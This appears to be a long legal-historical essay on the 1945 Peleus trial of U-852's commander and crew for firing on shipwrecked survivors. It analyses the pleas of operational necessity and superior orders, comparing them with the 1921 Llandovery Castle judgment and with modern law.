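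These seven officers decided both the facts and the law. The judge advocate, a barrister named Melford Stevenson, advised them and summed up the case, but he had no vote and they were free to ignore him. They pronounced all five men guilty without giving reasons. Lord Wright, who chaired the Commission, reasonably wrote in his foreword that a British judge advocate's address helps to explain the verdict that follows it. But when lawyers write that the Hamburg court "held" something about necessity or obedience, they are normally reporting what Stevenson told the officers, some of whom may have voted guilty on other grounds.

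The rules of evidence were also looser than in an ordinary English court. The officers could consider any document that looked authentic and seemed helpful. None of the three survivors came to Hamburg, so the court read their affidavits and the defence could not question them. The British seaman's affidavit repeated things the third officer had told him on the raft. When the defence objected, Stevenson agreed that an English court would have to exclude this hearsay, but he told the officers they could choose to admit it, and they did. The Leipzig judges had heard survivors in person. This difference probably mattered less because the accused admitted most of what they had done and argued mainly about what it meant.

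A British major who was a barrister defended Lenz, and German lawyers defended the other four. Arthur Wegner, a German professor of criminal and international law, also spoke for all five. An obvious weakness of this arrangement was that the same lawyer, Dr Pabst, defended Hoffmann, Weisspfennig and Schwender, and his best argument for Schwender was that Schwender had done less than the other two.

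The charge had to be clarified before the trial could start. It accused the men of being concerned in the killing of the crew of a ship they "had sunk", and the words "in violation of the laws and usages of war" followed. The defence pointed out that these words could apply to either the sinking or the killing. Colonel Halse, the prosecutor, replied that they applied only to the killing, so he was not accusing anyone of a crime for torpedoing the *Peleus*.

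Halse probably had a practical reason for leaving out the sinking. Eck had torpedoed the ship without warning, contrary to the London rules of 1936, but Allied submarines had done the same. When prosecutors at Nuremberg accused Karl Dönitz, the head of the U-boat force, of breaking those rules, his lawyer answered with evidence from the American Admiral Nimitz that the United States Navy had also sunk merchant ships without warning. Bennett describes how badly this damaged the prosecution. Halse avoided that argument in Hamburg by making the killing of the survivors the only crime before the court. His case was also simpler than the one at Leipzig, because the *Peleus* was not a hospital ship whose sinking Eck had to cover up.

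### Eck: the order

Eck admitted giving the order and said nobody above him had told him to. He argued that the rafts and wreckage would lead enemy aircraft to his submarine. His lawyer insisted that he had acted to remove traces, not out of cruelty.

Eck said that no human beings could be seen on the rafts when he opened fire, and that he thought the survivors had jumped into the water. Halse questioned him about his speech to the crew and asked what there was to feel sympathy about if he had only been shooting at debris: "Sympathy about the wreckage?" Eck answered that it had been quite clear to him that the survivors would die too, and he accepted that they would die as a result of his shooting.

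Both statements could be true. It was night, though the moon had risen, and men lying flat in the hollow of a raft would have been hard to see from a submarine. But the first statement is a weak defence, because he had heard survivors shouting, and his engineer had taken a man off a raft, questioned him and sent him back to it. Even if every survivor had jumped, they would have been swimming beside the rafts under fire, with nothing to hold on to once the rafts were gone. The ICRC sums up his position as ordering the destruction of wreckage while knowing that some of the shipwrecked would be hit and the rest would be much less likely to survive. Bennett thinks it uncertain whether the rafts or the people were the main target, and adds that in practice they were the same thing.

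Eck could have tried to shift responsibility to his superiors. He had on board the U-boat command's 1942 order against rescuing survivors. It ended with a reminder that the enemy had no regard for women and children when bombing German cities, and his words over the loudspeaker sound much like that reminder. The British Admiralty wanted him to say that the order led to the killings, because that would have incriminated Dönitz, but he always refused. Bennett quotes a November 1945 memorandum in which Admiralty officials admitted spending much time and thought on trying to persuade him.

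Bennett believes that Eck was protecting Dönitz, his former chief, and that his answers in court were deliberately unhelpful. Bennett may be right about the motive, but Eck may also have been telling the truth. Eck had said the same in June 1944, before there was a Nuremberg trial to protect Dönitz from. Many other commanders had sailed under the same order, and when the Admiralty searched its files in 1945 it found no other case of a U-boat commander deliberately trying to kill survivors. The order is therefore a poor explanation of what Eck did, although it may have made his decision easier.

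The court sentenced Eck to death.

### Hoffmann and Weisspfennig: the men who fired on his order

Eck ordered three men to shoot. August Hoffmann, a junior officer, admitted throwing grenades. One survivor said in an affidavit that a grenade had hit a man who died on the rafts, which is the closest the evidence came to connecting any of the accused with a particular death. Hoffmann's main defence was that he had followed his commander's order. His lawyer also argued that the prosecution had not proved the offence, and that the court should decide whether any killing was intentional or merely careless. The court sentenced him to death.

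Walter Weisspfennig, the submarine's doctor, fired a machine gun, although German naval regulations forbade medical officers to use weapons for offensive purposes. He told the court that he had disregarded the regulation because the commander had given him an order, but also that he did not regard his use of the gun that night as offensive. These explanations conflict, because if the firing was not offensive, there was no regulation to disregard. Perhaps he meant that destroying the rafts protected the submarine. That reading would make the regulation meaningless, because it would allow a doctor to shoot anyone whose death might make his own side safer.

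His other answers hurt him more. He realised there were survivors, knew what the Geneva Convention was, and understood that it protected him partly because he was a non-combatant. He said he did not know whether his regulations allowed him to refuse an order that conflicted with it. So he can hardly have missed that the order conflicted with a rule, but he was unsure whether he could act on that rule. Halse argued that his profession made his case worse. The court sentenced him to death too.

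### Lenz: the man who objected

Lenz, an engineering officer, held the same naval grade as Eck. When he heard that Eck meant to eliminate all traces of the sinking, he told Eck that he did not agree with the order. Eck replied that he was going to do it anyway. Lenz went below, wrote up what the survivors had told him, and took no part in the shooting. Eck confirmed the objection in court, so the evidence for it does not depend on Lenz's word alone.

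Later Lenz came up to the bridge and saw Wolfgang Schwender, an enlisted sailor, about to fire a machine gun. He took the gun from Schwender and fired it himself in the direction of the target, though nobody had ordered him to. He explained that he had long known Schwender as one of the worst sailors on the boat and thought him unworthy to carry out such an order. At the trial he repeated that if anyone was going to be hit, he did not want the bullets to come from such a poor soldier.

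Lenz's reason was strange, and it damaged his defence because it makes sense only if he expected the bullets to hit somebody. Eck could say that he saw nobody, and Schwender that he aimed at wood, but Lenz had explained his shooting by referring to the person he was shooting at. Halse told the court that the target was a human form on some wreckage, and that he could not understand how Lenz could plead superior orders.

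Lenz is the only one of the five known to have objected, and he did so before the first shot. Recognising that the order was wrong kept him away from the guns for a while, but he eventually joined in the firing. He did not stop anyone else, although he had the gun in his hands at one point and could have kept it. In the ICRC's *The Peleus Trial*, an abridged version of the case for teaching, students have to consider whether he should have prevented his subordinates from firing, or even arrested Eck.

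He received life imprisonment. The Commission supposed that the court had weighed his opposition to the order against the fact that he later joined in without being ordered to. KZ-Gedenkstätte Neuengamme's *Auftakt der Hamburger Prozesse* (2017), an exhibition panel, suggests that his early confession also helped save him from execution. Both are guesses, since the court did not explain the sentence.

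### Schwender: the only rating

Schwender was the only accused who was not an officer. He said he had fired under orders, at the wreckage, not at people. Pabst argued that Schwender had killed nobody, on purpose, through carelessness or by chance, and that if he deserved punishment, so did thousands of soldiers who had fired on orders at lifeless targets. The comparison works only if Schwender believed there was nobody on the wreckage. Halse said he must have known there were people on it.

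The court sentenced Schwender to 15 years. The Commission thought the court had probably treated the commander's order as an extenuating circumstance. That can be only part of the explanation, because Hoffmann and Weisspfennig had received the same order and were sentenced to death. Schwender's low rank, his age and the weaker evidence of what he had hit may all have counted. According to a question in Parliament five years later, he was 19 and Eck was standing beside him when he fired.

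### Executions and early releases

The accused had no right of appeal and could only petition the commander-in-chief of the British Army of the Rhine, who confirmed all five sentences on 12 November. Shortly before the executions another submarine officer, Heisig, cited the 1942 order in an affidavit as the explanation for the killings. Bennett thinks Heisig hoped to save the condemned men, but a firing squad in Hamburg shot Eck, Hoffmann and Weisspfennig on 30 November. Prosecutors later used Heisig's evidence against Dönitz at Nuremberg.

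Both prisoners were released early. A board reviewed the sentences of all German war criminals imprisoned by British military courts, and Lord Henderson, a Foreign Office minister, reported the results to the House of Lords in April 1950. According to Hansard (1950), the board recommended no reduction in Lenz's life sentence but did recommend one for Schwender, whose term was cut from 15 years to 10. In October the MP Reginald Paget asked for a further review, stressing Schwender's youth and the direct order. The government answered, according to Hansard, that Schwender would have to wait for the periodic reviews that applied to everyone. He left prison in December 1951, and Lenz followed in August 1952, less than seven years after the trial.

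## Operational necessity: what was pleaded and what was decided

Eck was the only defendant in either trial who based his defence on military necessity. His lawyer, Dr Todsen, opened by calling the shooting an "operational necessity", according to the Evening Star's *Torpedoed Peleus* (1945). Nobody seems to have raised this defence at Leipzig, so summaries of the two cases are wrong when they say, as they often do, that both courts rejected it. They also overstate what the Hamburg court decided.

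### Eck's case for destroying the rafts

Todsen's main witness was Captain Schnee, an officer at U-boat headquarters who had sunk about 30 Allied ships and had briefed Eck before he sailed. U-852 was one of the largest submarines in the German fleet, and therefore slow and vulnerable. Schnee had warned Eck that in recent months the navy had lost every boat of this type in the waters he had to cross. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, there were four, all with experienced commanders. Allied aircraft covered the area between Freetown and Ascension Island and worked with aircraft carriers, so once they detected a submarine they could follow it until they destroyed it.

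Eck was under orders to stay hidden as far as possible. He told the court that the rafts would show aircraft exactly where the *Peleus* had gone down, and that rafts at that stage of the war could carry modern signalling equipment. Schnee confirmed that an aircraft could spot the traces of a sinking for several days afterwards. Asked whether Eck should have used the night to get away, he replied that even in the best conditions the boat could have covered only about 150 sea miles, which would have made no difference to air reconnaissance.

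Together, these points make a serious argument. If aircraft found the debris, they would know that a submarine was nearby, and one night's run would not take it out of their reach. On this view, the only real protection was to stop them from finding the debris. U-852 had more than sixty men on board, and Eck said he believed it was in acute danger, if not virtually lost, unless he sank the rafts. At Nuremberg, Dönitz did not approve of Eck's actions but said, as Bennett quotes him, that Eck had faced "a very grave decision" as the man responsible for his boat and crew.

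Eck also cited an incident from September 1942, when U-156, commanded by Werner Hartenstein, sank the British liner *Laconia* off West Africa with 1,800 Italian prisoners of war aboard. Hartenstein called in other submarines to help with the rescue, took lifeboats in tow and displayed Red Cross flags, but an American bomber attacked him anyway. (The United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of Eck's evidence mistakenly gives "Hartenstein" as the name of a ship.) Eck concluded that the enemy put military reasons before saving survivors, and he thought this justified his own measures.

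The *Laconia* incident, which led to the 1942 order against rescue, is good evidence that a submarine took a serious risk by rescuing people. But Eck could have avoided that risk by leaving, so the incident does not help explain why he stayed and fired. His conclusion about the enemy's priorities is an argument from retaliation, and it would have applied even if the rafts had posed no danger to him.

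The recent losses showed that these waters were very dangerous, but Eck needed to show that floating wreckage made them so. Schnee attributed the losses to the size of the boats and the strength of the air cover. Neither he nor Eck is reported as saying that aircraft had found any of the lost boats by following the debris of a ship the boat had sunk.

The point about signalling equipment was easier to answer. Eck had already steered up to a raft to have a survivor questioned. If he was worried about transmitters, he could also have had the rafts searched and any equipment thrown into the sea. That would have taken a few minutes and left the men with something to float on.

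### Whether the shooting could have hidden the sinking

Melford Stevenson, the judge advocate, concentrated on whether Eck's method could have worked. He asked the officers of the court whether firing a machine gun at rafts and large pieces of wreckage was an effective way to destroy every trace of a sinking. He also asked if it wasn't obvious that a patch of oil would remain, showing any aircraft that a ship had recently sunk there.

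The facts supported him on the first question. Eck turned to grenades only after realising during the night that gunfire would not sink the rafts, and the grenades did not sink all of them either. The remaining debris apparently never led aircraft to him, but he could not have known that in March, so it should not count against him. He could see at the time that the rafts were still floating, and he carried on shooting.

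Eck's evidence about the timing damaged his defence. In the cross-examination that Bennett quotes from the trial record, the prosecutor asked why he had not got away as quickly as possible. Eck answered that he "did not see any immediate danger on this night" and had stayed to destroy the rafts. He denied that leaving would have been much safer. These answers are consistent if he expected the danger to come with daylight, when aircraft could see the debris. But in that case the hours of darkness were his best chance to get away from the wreckage, and he stayed for about half of them.

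A rough calculation shows how much this delay helped any aircraft searching for Eck. If ten hours of darkness remained after the sinking and U-852 could make 15 knots on the surface, he could have been 150 sea miles away by dawn, Schnee's figure, had he left at once. An aircraft that found the debris at dawn would then have had to search about 70,700 square miles. After five hours at the scene he could get only 75 miles away, which reduced the area to about 17,700 square miles, a quarter of the size. An aircraft flying at 150 knots and watching a strip ten miles wide would need about 47 hours to cover the larger circle and about 12 hours to cover the smaller one. Schnee was right that aircraft could reach any point in either circle, but wrong if he meant that the distance made no difference to their chances of finding the U-boat.

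A submarine that spends half the night at the scene can get only half as far by dawn, so the search area falls to a quarter whatever the submarine's speed. Eck told the court that U-852 could do about 5 knots on the surface. Bennett calls this a lie, because the maximum for this type was 19.2 knots. But 5 knots would have contradicted Eck's own witness, so he may have misunderstood the question, or someone may have recorded the number wrongly.

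On the same numbers, staying to shoot would have lowered Eck's overall risk only if it cut the chance of aircraft finding the debris by more than three quarters. This assumes that once they have found it, their chance of catching him is inversely proportional to the area they have to search. If he stays, that area is a quarter of the size, so their chance of catching him is four times as high. If the chance that they find the debris is *p* when he leaves it alone and *q* when he shoots at it first, his overall risk is lower only if 4*q* is less than *p*.

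That is the result if aircraft find the debris at the first dawn. Eck's position improves if they find it later, because the lost hours matter less after he has run for more nights. The table assumes that he covers another 150 miles each night and hardly moves by day.

| Debris found at | Area if he left at once (square miles) | Area if he stayed five hours (square miles) | Cut in the chance of discovery needed to justify staying |
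|---|---|---|---|
| First dawn | 70,700 | 17,700 | 75% |
| Second dawn | 282,700 | 159,000 | 44% |
| Third dawn | 636,200 | 441,800 | 31% |

The model leaves out the risk of sitting on the surface for five hours with a searchlight on, which also counts against staying. It also treats all debris alike, although a large raft is easier to see than a plank. So a commander could reasonably think that breaking up the largest pieces was worth some delay. It is much harder to believe that it was worth five hours when the rafts would not sink and an oil slick might be visible anyway. And a small advantage would not establish necessity, because Eck had to show that he had no other reasonable way to save his boat.

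### What Schnee said he would have done

Stevenson ended his remarks on necessity by citing Schnee's evidence. He asked whether a commander mainly concerned with saving his crew and boat would not have done what Schnee "said he would have done" and left "at the highest possible speed at the earliest possible moment".

The cross-examination printed in the United Nations War Crimes Commission report does not plainly match this. The prosecutor asked Schnee what he would have done in Eck's place, and Schnee said he did not know the case well enough to answer. When Stevenson also pressed him, Schnee replied that with the war over he could not put himself in such a difficult position. Stevenson asked whether peace had deprived him of his imagination. Schnee finally said that he would have tried his best to save lives under all circumstances, as all U-boat commanders did, and that he could explain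 the case only by supposing that Eck had lost his nerve. Stevenson asked whether this meant that he would not have done what Eck did if he had kept his nerve, and Schnee answered, "I would not have done it."

None of these answers mentions leaving at high speed. Schnee's only reported comment on leaving is that it would have gained very little. If that is all he said, Stevenson presented the defence's best witness on the value of flight as supporting the opposite view in his last advice to the court on this point.

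The mismatch may come from the report, which summarises most of the evidence and gives only some exchanges word for word. Schnee may have said something closer to Stevenson's version in a part the editors left out. The obvious place to look is John Cameron's 1948 edition of the trial, which *Derek Law's Bibliography* describes as a verbatim account. The seven officers had heard Schnee themselves, so they did not depend on Stevenson's paraphrase.

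Even without the paraphrase, Schnee's answers badly damaged Eck's defence. A defendant who pleads necessity claims that a commander who weighed the situation properly would have had to do the same. Schnee knew the danger of those waters better than anyone else in the courtroom, and he thought that only a man who had lost his nerve would have done what Eck did. Losing his nerve might be a reason for a lighter sentence, but it contradicts the defence. Schnee added that U-boat headquarters had not approved of killing survivors while he was on its staff, and that an order against it had been in force since the start of the war.

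Other commanders' conduct supports the same conclusion. Many of them faced Allied aircraft and had strong reason to hide their sinkings, but the Admiralty searched its files and found no second case like the *Peleus*. If the danger from debris had left a submarine no choice, there should have been other such cases.

### What the Hamburg verdict settled

Stevenson left open the possibility that necessity could justify killing survivors. He told the officers that lawyers had often discussed whether a belligerent may kill an unarmed person to save his own life, and that circumstances might arise in which such a killing "might be justified", but he did not describe any. He told them to decide the case on Eck's own evidence, and then asked them about the wreckage, the oil and the five hours.

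The United Nations War Crimes Commission rightly concluded in its notes on the trial that the case contains "no decision" on whether, or how far, operational necessity can make it lawful to shoot helpless survivors. The court did not need to decide this because Eck could have saved his ship and crew more effectively without the shooting.

The usual summary probably comes from the headnote of the same report, which states that the pleas of necessity and superior orders "were held not to free the accused from responsibility". That is true of the result, since all five men were convicted. But the notes fifteen pages later deny that the court laid down a rule against the necessity defence, which a reader who stops at the headnote will naturally assume it did.

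The court gave no reasons, so even the Commission's version attributes a little too much to it. Its members may have agreed with Stevenson that the shooting was useless, thought that no danger could justify it, or disbelieved Eck and concluded that he was firing at the men all along.

The defence Stevenson left open was also narrower than the one Eck was using. Stevenson spoke of a person who kills to save his own life, whereas operational necessity can cover killing to save a vessel or complete a mission, even when the crew could survive the loss of both. Nothing in Stevenson's summing-up suggests that he thought a mission could justify killing people in the water. The Commission conflated the two defences when it described the open question as one about operational necessity.

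In another case in the same volume, an American military commission tried the staff of the Hadamar sanatorium, who had killed patients with poison. Some of them pleaded coercion or necessity, but according to the note on the trial, the commission considered the defence "established neither in fact nor in law". For the *Peleus*, the editors reported only that the defence failed on the facts.

### Patzig was hiding a crime

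The accounts of the Leipzig trial record no plea that the lifeboats endangered U-86. Patzig was missing, Dithmar and Boldt stayed silent, and their defence depended partly on doubt about whether the boats had been the target. That doubt would have been hard to reconcile with a claim that firing on the boats was necessary. The naval expert's theory that Patzig thought he saw small British warships comes closest to a claim of danger. But on that theory Patzig believed he was fighting an enemy vessel, so it does not address whether danger can justify shooting at survivors.

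The evidence about Patzig's motive leaves little room for a necessity argument. According to the Morning Post correspondent, he found no proof that the ship had served a military purpose and then decided to remove all trace of his crime. The court also thought he feared the political consequences if the truth came out. A lawyer could still have argued necessity on the ground that survivors who reached land or met a patrol could have told the British where U-86 was. The British did not know about the sinking because the ship's wireless was wrecked.

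A commander trying to save his submarine needs to hide it only from the enemy, and only until he has got away. Patzig also hid the sinking from his own navy. The false track on his chart could not mislead a British destroyer, and his crew's promise of silence did nothing to protect the boat that night. He was protecting himself, and perhaps his government, from the consequences of an attack he knew was forbidden.

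Necessity cannot justify that kind of concealment, because the defence requires a legitimate purpose. An air force may lawfully try to sink an enemy submarine, and the submarine may lawfully try to escape. Escaping responsibility for a crime is not a military aim, and if it were, every war criminal could justify killing the witnesses.

The motives of removing wreckage and removing witnesses can look identical, since Eck too spoke of eliminating all traces. A commander can also have both. Once Eck's men had fired on the rafts, any survivor could testify against him, which gave him a second reason to leave nobody alive. No evidence shows that he acted on it, and his log, which recorded the torpedoing, is some evidence against it. A version of his argument about wreckage returned in 2025 after an American strike on a boat. The weakness of the argument is always that destroying the debris also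 kills the witnesses, so a court has to infer from other conduct which of the two the commander wanted.

Nobody pleaded necessity at Leipzig, so the 1921 judgment is no authority on whether the plea can succeed. The prosecutor in Hamburg quoted its statement that killing shipwrecked people who have taken refuge in lifeboats is forbidden, and Stevenson advised the court to start from that principle. The Leipzig judges stated it without an exception for danger to the attacker, but they had no reason to consider one.

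### Whether necessity could ever succeed

In its teaching version of the case, the ICRC asks students whether firing on survivors could be justified today if it were the only way for a submarine to remain undetected. Under the 1949 Convention the answer has to be no, because the words "in all circumstances" plainly include being hunted by aircraft. Survivors near a submarine are nearly always inconvenient, so an exception on that ground would leave them almost no protection. If the rules already balance military need against humanity, as the German defence ministry's manual holds, the question should not arise.

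The same exercise includes a separate question about firing to save one's own life. This is closer to what Stevenson had in mind, and it is harder to answer. Even if the act broke the law of war, a criminal court may excuse the person who did it, because someone who kills under an extreme threat may not deserve punishment.

Ordinary criminal law gave Stevenson little support for his reservation. In 1842 an American court tried Alexander Holmes, a sailor who had helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Justice Baldwin told the jury that a person is not generally obliged to sacrifice his own life to save another's, but that sailors owe a special duty to their passengers. The jury convicted Holmes of manslaughter.

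The English case of Dudley and Stephens (1884) went further, on facts in which two starving castaways had killed and eaten a cabin boy. The findings of fact, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Punishment & Abolition*, were about as favourable to a plea of necessity as possible: no sail was in sight, the men would probably have died before anyone found them, and there was no appreciable chance of saving anyone except by killing someone. The judges still held that the killing was murder. Stevenson, an English barrister, was therefore allowing for a defence that English courts had refused to men in a far worse position than Eck, although he was advising on the laws of war and English murder law did not bind him.

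Diplomats had taken a position like Stevenson's a century earlier. In 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American vessel that was supplying rebels. Britain pleaded self-preservation. The United States accepted that a real necessity for self-defence would have justified the raid, but denied that there had been one. In Hamburg, Professor Wegner cited the incident in support of the plea of superior orders, and the United Nations War Crimes Commission replied that it illustrates self-preservation instead. It would not have helped Eck plead self-preservation either, since he testified that he saw no immediate danger.

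In modern treaty law, Article 31 of the Rome Statute lists grounds on which the International Criminal Court must acquit someone who committed a forbidden act. Two of them resemble Eck's argument.

The first, in paragraph 1(c), is self-defence. It covers a person who acts reasonably, and in proportion to the danger, to defend himself or someone else against an imminent and unlawful use of force. For war crimes, it also covers the defence of property essential for survival or for accomplishing a military mission. Eck's submarine, which was on patrol, could count as such property, but the force must still be both unlawful and imminent. An Allied aircraft that attacks a German submarine in wartime is acting lawfully, and no aircraft had appeared. The men on the rafts were not using force against anyone. Under the same paragraph, taking part in a defensive military operation is not in itself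 enough for an acquittal.

The second ground, in paragraph 1(d), is duress, which includes what many legal systems call necessity. The threat may come from another person or from circumstances beyond the accused's control, and it does not have to be unlawful. It must be of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm. The accused must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid it, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he wants to avoid.

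Eck might have met the last condition, because there were over sixty men on his submarine and probably fewer than twenty in the water. He would have failed the others, because leaving was a reasonable alternative and the threat, by his own account, was not imminent. It is also uncertain whether judges would apply the clause to soldiers who kill protected people. A year before states adopted the Statute, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. Article 31 contains no such exclusion, but it leaves the court to decide what was reasonable.

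A harder case than Eck's would be a damaged submarine that cannot dive. An enemy aircraft is approaching, the pilot has not yet seen the submarine, and a man on a raft is about to fire a flare. The commander shoots him. Here the danger is imminent, and the killing might save the crew. Self-defence still fails, because the aircraft's attack would be lawful. Duress is arguable, but the commander would have to explain why he did not surrender or abandon the boat, which might have saved his men with the loss of only the submarine. The duress clause protects people from death and injury and does not mention property or missions. If his real reason for shooting was to keep the submarine in the war, he has no defence under either paragraph.

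## Superior orders: how each court decided that the subordinates must have known

Eck pleaded necessity because he had made the decision himself. The men who fired on his orders pleaded superior orders, as Dithmar and Boldt had done in the Llandovery Castle trial. Both courts still convicted the subordinates, reasoning that they must have known the order was unlawful. But the Leipzig judges asked what Dithmar and Boldt themselves had known, while the officers judging the Peleus case in Hamburg heard advice about what would have been obvious to anyone.

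### The Leipzig reasoning on paragraph 47

Under paragraph 47 of the German Military Penal Code, if a subordinate broke the criminal law by carrying out an order in the course of duty, only the superior who gave the order was responsible. ICRC's *The Hostages Trial*, an abridged report of a later American trial at Nuremberg, includes the judges' quotation of the exception that mattered at Leipzig. The subordinate was also punishable "if it was known to him" that the order involved an infringement of civil or military law. The paragraph did not mention what he ought to have known, so on its wording a sailor who stupidly failed to see that an order was criminal was not guilty.

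The judges therefore had to establish what two men who refused to talk had been thinking. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal quoted the central passage of their reasoning when it tried members of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS killing squads. Under that reasoning, a subordinate has no duty to question an order and may assume it is lawful. A navy could hardly work otherwise, since a gunner cannot investigate every target. The subordinate loses this protection if the order is "universally known to everybody, including also the accused" to be against the law beyond any doubt. The judges thought such orders rare but held that Patzig's was one.

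The Leipzig court held that killing defenceless people in lifeboats could be nothing but a breach of law, and that the accused, as professional naval officers, were well aware of this. The naval expert had testified that nobody is entitled to kill defenceless people. The accused also knew the facts, because the questioning of the people in the boats had quickly shown who they were. The court concluded that Dithmar and Boldt could only have gathered from Patzig's order that he wanted to use them to break the law, so they should have refused.

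The judges used the general obviousness of the order's unlawfulness as evidence that the accused actually knew of it, as paragraph 47 required. If general obviousness had been enough for a conviction, they would not have needed the words "including also the accused". Courts often infer knowledge this way, because few defendants admit to it. A man who buys a new car for a tenth of its price probably knows it is stolen, but he can still be acquitted if he shows that he had a good reason to think otherwise.

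Karl Neumann had such a reason. He had torpedoed the *Dover Castle*, another British hospital ship, in the Mediterranean in 1917 and, according to Neuner, was charged with murdering six men. The Reichsgericht acquitted him on 4 June 1921, six weeks before it convicted Dithmar and Boldt. The German Admiralty had ordered attacks on hospital ships in those waters because, it claimed, the enemy was misusing them, and Neumann believed that the ships had lost their protection. Even the public prosecutor asked for an acquittal, arguing that a subordinate could be convicted only if he was aware that the authority giving the order intended a crime. Dithmar and Boldt had no comparable explanation from their government. Patzig broke the navy's orders by attacking the ship, and there was no directive to shell lifeboats.

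The judges called the rule universally known, which is in some tension with the fact that no treaty stated it expressly and they reached it by analogy. A sailor can know that a killing is criminal without knowing which treaty forbids it, and the men below deck on U-86 seem to have done so. But the evidence mainly showed that the act was recognisably wrong, and the judges assumed that anyone who saw this also knew it was illegal. That assumption is fair for career officers, but it would have been less safe for a young conscript who believed that a commander's order settled the legal question.

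### What the defence relied on in Hamburg

Dr Pabst, representing the three men Eck had ordered to fire, argued that paragraph 47 still applied to them in March 1944. In the United Nations War Crimes Commission's printed translation, a subordinate was punishable only if he knew that the order concerned an action with "a criminal purpose". This is narrower than the wording quoted from Leipzig. A man might know that shooting at occupied rafts was forbidden and still believe that his commander's purpose was to save the U-boat. On that reading, Eck's argument about aircraft could have helped his subordinates even though it failed for him.

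The report does not show Pabst making this point. He compared the two hospital ship cases and argued that a subordinate was punishable only if he knew the order was illegal, as Dithmar and Boldt had and Neumann had not. But Neumann had received a general directive that included a legal reason. Hoffmann, Weisspfennig and Schwender had only an order from one commander on one night. In its written instructions, the U-boat command told crews not to rescue survivors but did not tell crews to shoot them.

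Pabst was wrong to add that the British government had acquiesced in Neumann's acquittal and so had accepted the principle behind it. According to Hansard (1921), the Attorney General, Sir Gordon Hewart, told the House of Commons nine days after the acquittal that it was not a question of accepting or rejecting the ruling. He also said that nothing that had happened at Leipzig impaired the Allies' rights under the peace treaty. He understood that acting under orders was a valid defence in German law, but said, "In our law that is not the case." Hewart had not yet received the full judgment, and he made the German rule sound simpler than it was.

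Professor Wegner argued that since the *Caroline* raid of 1837, a person acting in a public force under his government's authority had not been personally answerable. Later events give his argument some support. In 1840 the New York State authorities arrested a man named McLeod for killing an American during the raid. Britain demanded his release because the raid had been a public act done under orders. The American Secretary of State agreed that, once Britain had acknowledged the raid as its own act, the individuals involved should not be held personally responsible in the ordinary courts.

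But the New York courts refused to release McLeod, and he stood trial. He won an acquittal by proving an alibi, not by pleading obedience to orders. The United Nations War Crimes Commission also pointed out that Britain and the United States were at peace and Britain claimed the raid was lawful. A government that defends an act as its own can reasonably ask other states to deal with it directly. No government had avowed the shooting of the *Peleus* survivors, and Eck told the court that the decision was his alone.

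Wegner's more interesting argument was that an individual German of that generation deserved some indulgence for being confused about right and wrong. He said that Germans had regarded the Leipzig ruling as treason and treated its defenders as traitors. Jurists in several countries, including Britain and America, had taught that the command of the nation was the highest law, he said. Foreign governments, he added, had recognised Hitler's regime without the excuse of living in fear of it.

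If the test is what a man actually knew, his schooling is relevant. Schwender was seven or eight when Hitler came to power. But Lenz's objection and the low morale that prompted Eck's speech count against Wegner's theory. These men had served the same regime, and several seem to have felt that something was badly wrong.

Wegner also argued that many rules of war were too vague for individuals to follow when states themselves could not agree on them. He quoted an American professor, Charles Fenwick, on the German army's devastation of French territory in 1917. Fenwick said it was hard to tell whether a given act of destruction was illegal, because the prohibitions were conditional. That is a good argument about destroying property, which the law permits when military need requires it, but it does not extend easily to killing people who cannot fight. The defence also promised evidence that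 both sides had come to accept attacks on lifeboats in emergencies. Such a practice might have made the rule uncertain, and Stevenson advised the court to hear the evidence, but the defence never substantiated the claim.

### The British manual and its change in April 1944

The most helpful text for the defence was paragraph 443 of the chapter on the laws of war in the British *Manual of Military Law*. It stated that soldiers who broke the rules of warfare on the orders of their government or commander "are not war criminals and cannot therefore be punished by the enemy". The enemy could punish only the officials and commanders who gave the orders. The paragraph came from Oppenheim's treatise. It remained the War Office's official statement of the law until April 1944 and was still in force on the night the *Peleus* sank.

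A few weeks later the War Office replaced it. Under the new text, an order did not stop an act from being a war crime and did not, in principle, protect the person who carried it out. A court had to take into account that soldiers must obey orders that are "not obviously unlawful", and that they cannot scrupulously weigh an order's legality under war discipline. But soldiers were bound to obey only lawful orders, and they could not escape liability for acts that "both violate unchallenged rules of warfare and outrage the general sentiment of humanity". The United States made a similar change to its field manual that November.

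Britain changed the manual's paragraph on superior orders after the killings and before the trial, so it appeared to be trying the defendants under a new rule. The United Nations War Crimes Commission replied that the manual was not legislation but a description of the law, which a court could accept or reject on its merits. If the old paragraph had been mistaken, correcting it did not change anyone's legal position. According to the ICRC extract, the American judges in the Hostages case, who tried German generals for reprisal killings in the Balkans, likewise held that army regulations are not a competent source of international law, though they may be evidence of custom.

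This reply correctly describes the manual's status but only briefly addresses its value as evidence. Lawyers infer customary law from what states do and officially declare, and Britain had been declaring for about thirty years that it would not punish enemy subordinates. The judges in the Hostages case argued that, since national manuals conflicted, states had never generally accepted superior orders as a defence. A defendant could respond that the same conflict suggests states had not generally accepted the opposite rule either, and criminal courts normally give the accused the benefit of the doubt.

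A better answer is that the change was not unfair to these men. The rule against retroactive punishment protects people who could not have known that they could be punished. Nobody on U-852 is reported to have relied on a British army manual, and paragraph 47 had long made German sailors punishable for knowingly carrying out criminal orders. Pabst himself insisted that the paragraph applied. His clients could therefore object only that the British had no right to punish them, which is much weaker than claiming that their conduct had been lawful.

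One of the defence lawyers tried to have the new text disregarded. He cited the *Zamora* case of 1916, in which the Privy Council held that executive orders did not bind British prize courts, which rule on ships captured in war. He argued that an amendment issued by the War Office should have even less force. But the same reasoning would deprive the old paragraph of binding force, because the War Office had issued that too. Stevenson then read him the new manual's statement that soldiers are bound to obey lawful orders only, and its words about outraging humanity, and asked whether he disputed it. The lawyer said he was not prepared to dispute it. That left the defence with little to argue except that shooting at the rafts was not such an outrage.

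### The summing-up in Hamburg

Stevenson began his advice on obedience with the law as the new manual stated it. No one had a duty to obey an unlawful order, and an order neither changed the character of a war crime nor gave immunity to the person who committed it. Taken alone, these rules would exclude the plea of superior orders entirely.

The judge advocate in the Peleus trial told the court that no sailor or soldier can carry "a library of international law" with him or consult a professor about a command. If it had taken careful study to decide whether Eck's order was lawful, the court might well think it unfair to hold his subordinates responsible. But if carrying out the order involved killing helpless survivors, he said, it must have been obvious "to the most rudimentary intelligence" that the order was unlawful.

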